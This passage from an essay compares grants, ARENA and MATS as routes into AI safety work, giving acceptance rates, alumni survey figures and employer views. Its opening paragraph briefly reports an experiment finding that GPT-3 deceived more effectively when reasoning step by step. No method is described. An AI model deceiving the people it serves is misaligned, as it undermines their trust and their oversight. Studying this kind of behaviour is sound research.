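Some of the trouble wasn't Bailey's fault. The projects Evans had for his group weren't ready when the participants arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another participant tested whether GPT-3 got better at deception when it reasoned step by step. They found that it did and wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish it, in case it helped people make AI models more capable. Bailey disagreed but went along, and afterwards he was less inclined to start things on his own. He also spent program time on his mathematics, partly because the people around him were so ambitious about solving the whole alignment problem.

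He still recommends MATS to people who have a clear idea of what they want to do in alignment and are ready for the next step. He suggests that others think carefully before going just because it seems generally helpful.

MATS was probably more useful to Bailey than his output there suggests. He met Joseph Bloom, who later collaborated with him, in an office that the program encouraged participants to visit. When he applied for evaluation jobs at the end of 2023, he relied on his experience with language models as well as his engineering. By then GPT-4 had come out and governments were paying attention, so his old objection to evaluations no longer applied.

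### A month at ARENA

The former MIRI contractor had a much better time in a program than alone. MIRI has traditionally held that its own research is very hard, but that nobody else's is on track to make AI safe. When the contract ended, the contractor read, thought and talked to people to decide whether this was right, with a deadline of the end of September. They still had no answer by then, so they carried on for two more months without a new deadline. They grew embarrassed about how little they had done, stopped wanting to talk to anyone, and began to dread sitting down at their desk.

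They got unstuck when they stopped trying to work out which research was best and choose their skills accordingly, and applied for whatever training was available. In January they went to London for ARENA, where they easily worked ten-hour days. They explained their half-formed ideas to other participants, and by the middle of the month they had a plan for some experiments. A researcher at Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked in the same office and spent a weekend helping them build a first version. SPAR then gave them a team of four to continue the project.

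The contractor says this one month made an enormous difference. ARENA may be getting a little too much credit, because some of the ideas came from the months of reading. Someone working through a curriculum alone might also have drifted less, since a curriculum settles what to do next. But they wouldn't have had an office full of people to explain ideas to.

Bailey warns people against joining a program without a clear aim, but the contractor did that and benefited. I think this is because the programs differ. ARENA teaches everyone the same engineering skills, which are useful in several kinds of research. At MATS, the choice of mentor largely determines what a participant works on for three months, so a vague aim is a bigger problem there.

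### Grants before and after programs

After doing well in the ARENA program, Bloom applied to the LTFF for money to do research. The fund manager advised him to look for a job first, because people are generally more productive inside an organization, and funded him in case he didn't find one. This was sensible because Bloom could look for a job without giving up a secure income. The advice also shows that at least one manager considered independent work second best, even for a strong applicant.

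The LTFF also funded structured programs. It gave MATS $316,000 in 2022 and often funded participants' own projects afterwards. The fund manager who wrote up the grant saw MATS as worse than an internship in one respect, because participants have fewer natural routes into a job with a manager. In MATS alumni data from 2025, nine of the ten respondents from the fourth cohort had received funding after the program.

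Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, and 21.5 percent of them had done at least one other fellowship. Clay found that 13 people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The real numbers are probably higher, because he relied on LinkedIn profiles, where people often leave out less competitive programs. One reader wondered how many people join a second fellowship mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant.

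### What became of the grantees

The most detailed public evidence on how LTFF grants turned out dates from 2021. An outside evaluator looked up 23 grants, worth about $804,000 in total, from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Six had gone better than expected and five about as well as expected. Three had fallen short, three had failed, and the evaluator found very little information about the other six.

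That makes 11 successes out of 23, or 11 out of 17 without the unknown cases. Ignoring the unknown cases is risky because they account for more than a third of the money, but counting them all as failures would also be wrong. When the evaluator followed up on some grantees with little online presence, some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The ratings are rough, since the evaluator relied on brief searches and judged each grant mostly against its own purpose. The evaluator also left out five more grants because of conflicts of interest.

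Only one of the 23 grants was for upskilling, so the review can't show how often such grants succeed. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to do significantly better, which is a discouraging hint because upskilling grants mostly go to people who haven't.

In 2023, a reader asked the LTFF what share of its upskilling grantees were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund had no public answer, but it was evaluating past grants, including upskilling grants, and wanted outside groups to help. Its own rough checks suggested that these grants were often pretty useful, and it hoped to share something within a few months. No results seem to have appeared before the fund closed in 2026.

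### What became of the program participants

Structured programs have published more, including how hard they are to get into. The table combines ARENA's reports on its January 2026 course and the next one with *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS application data.

| Round | Applications | Offers | Offer rate | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, January 2026 | About 370 | 34 | 9% | 29 |
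| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 | 6% | 27 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 6% | About 120 |

ARENA had accepted four of its January participants in earlier rounds. For the second course, ARENA gives two figures for the number of offers, 30 and 35. The higher figure fits better, since eight people dropped out before the start and 27 arrived.

A place in either program is now harder to get than an LTFF grant was, even when the fund later accepted 19 percent of applications, though that rate covers every kind of project. Many research fellowships are even more selective. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), they accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, although 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish a fellowship this year.

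MATS reports that about 80 percent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but its survey data leave the share less certain. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programs, or 46 percent, answered a MATS survey. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. The true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90 percent, if they had all stayed. People who have left are probably less likely to answer, so I expect the true figure to be below the 78 percent among respondents.

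A later survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents, but the published analysis doesn't give a response rate. Clay also estimated about 80 percent for his nine fellowships. He calls this figure directional because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of who counted as working in AI safety. His profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni and probably overrepresent people who stayed.

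ARENA surveyed everyone who finished, but it did so on the last day, when it was too early to know much about careers. Of the 26 who finished in June, six had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, all of them since before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through ARENA or its office. Of the 29 who finished in January, four were in hiring processes and nobody reported a confirmed job.

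ARENA asked its June participants how long its four weeks of taught material would have taken them to learn alone, and their average guess was 9.6 weeks. They thought reinforcement learning would have taken 3.3 weeks instead of one, but evaluations only 1.3. At the weekly cost of Bailey's grant, saving five or six weeks would be worth about $17,000, before subtracting what ARENA spends on teaching and housing.

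These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course and hadn't tried the alternative. They also assume the person would have kept going alone. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work, rather than speed. If that's typical, ARENA matters most to people who wouldn't have finished alone, and less to someone like Bailey, who did some work every week.

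### Why the figures can't be compared

The 80 percent from MATS is not comparable to the 11 successes out of 23, because MATS counts people who work in the field, while the evaluator asked whether each grant had achieved its purpose. A grantee who completed every planned course and then returned to ordinary software work could count as a success for the evaluator but not for MATS.

Programs also choose people who were likely to do well anyway. Eight of ARENA's 26 June participants came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and twelve had or were working toward a doctorate. The LTFF selected its grantees too, but from different applicants and on looser criteria. Nobody has published what happened to similar people who got neither a grant nor a place in a program.

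MATS could get a much better estimate of what its program adds, and fairly cheaply. In summer 2026, its mentors put 63 people on a waiting list after ranking them below those who received offers. In two years, MATS could compare the ones who never got a place with the lowest-ranked people who did. The LTFF could have done the same with applicants it narrowly rejected.

Even in a careful study, researchers would have to decide how to classify people who did both funded self-study and a structured program. Bailey now counts as a success for MATS and for the LTFF, and each can reasonably claim some credit. The 29 percent of MATS alumni who were working independently in 2024 would also be hard to classify, since some of them were probably living on grants.

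### What employers look for

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Many organizations had promising junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired people who could work with little supervision. They gave the most weight to having worked with an applicant directly or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications.

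MATS runs a program that supplies this kind of recommendation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and it describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. But the findings fit what its alumni say. When the 2025 survey asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Studying alone can provide the skills, but it does little to provide the other three benefits.

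A grantee who finishes a curriculum therefore still needs someone in the field who has seen them work. A tutor paid by the hour can't say much about how the grantee handles a research project. A month on a senior researcher's project would meet that need better, even if the grantee covered less of the curriculum.

AI is also changing which skills are worth learning. The interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. They found senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice bad code, while juniors often accept it. This makes several years in an ordinary engineering job look more valuable, and a few months learning to implement standard algorithms look less valuable.

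The interviews give one reason to favor independent work. Employers had trouble finding people with research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising questions and scope a project sensibly. Some also said a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether someone can do well without close supervision. Someone who has chosen and finished a good project alone has already shown some independence, provided an experienced researcher has looked at the result.

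### Which to try first

People who could already do a job in the field should apply for jobs first, as the fund manager advised Bloom, and ask for a grant as a backup.

For a software engineer who knows little machine learning, as Bailey was in 2022, ARENA is a better first target than MATS. But ARENA isn't meant for complete beginners. Applicants take a coding test, and the June participants rated their knowledge of neural networks at 5.7 out of 10 on arrival. Applications for that course opened three months before it began, which left time to study in the evenings without a grant. A longer grant makes more sense for people who don't get in or can't spend five weeks in London.

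Someone who has the basics and knows which subfield they want should try MATS, and talk to prospective mentors before choosing one. MATS pays $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. This is much less cash per month than Bailey's grant, but MATS provides a mentor. Some mentors work remotely, which may suit people who can't move.

People who know the basics but haven't chosen a subfield can easily lose months reading about which research matters most. I suggest they try two or three short projects in different areas, through SPAR or on a small grant, and set a date for choosing between them.

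Programs will reject most applicants at least once. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant who had published research in mathematics but had no machine learning on their résumé. Two other fellowships turned them down, and so did eight of the nine MATS mentor groups they applied to. The ninth, at OpenAI, accepted them. They spent 35 to 40 hours on the whole process but only about two on the first stage, so an applicant rejected early loses little time. They now recommend applying to three to five groups and writing better answers for each.

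Applying again is also reasonable. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, from the same unsigned analysis, reports that mentors ranked 15.2 percent of returning applicants in summer 2026 and 6.2 percent of new ones. People who came close or have improved since are more likely to reapply, so the gap doesn't show how much another year of study helps. Selection is also noisy. In the analysis, application materials explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated the people they had taken, depending on the cohort.

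In 2026, only about one in ten applications failed the first screen, which was meant to remove people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Those applicants probably need months of study or work experience before they reapply. Another 615 applications reached the mentors, who didn't rank them, and those applicants could reasonably apply again without changing much.

A rejected applicant who wants a grant would do better to use it for a short project with an experienced collaborator, who can recommend them afterwards, than for another curriculum alone. If the next round of applications also fails and nobody they have worked with is keen to keep working with them, an ordinary machine-learning job is probably the better choice.
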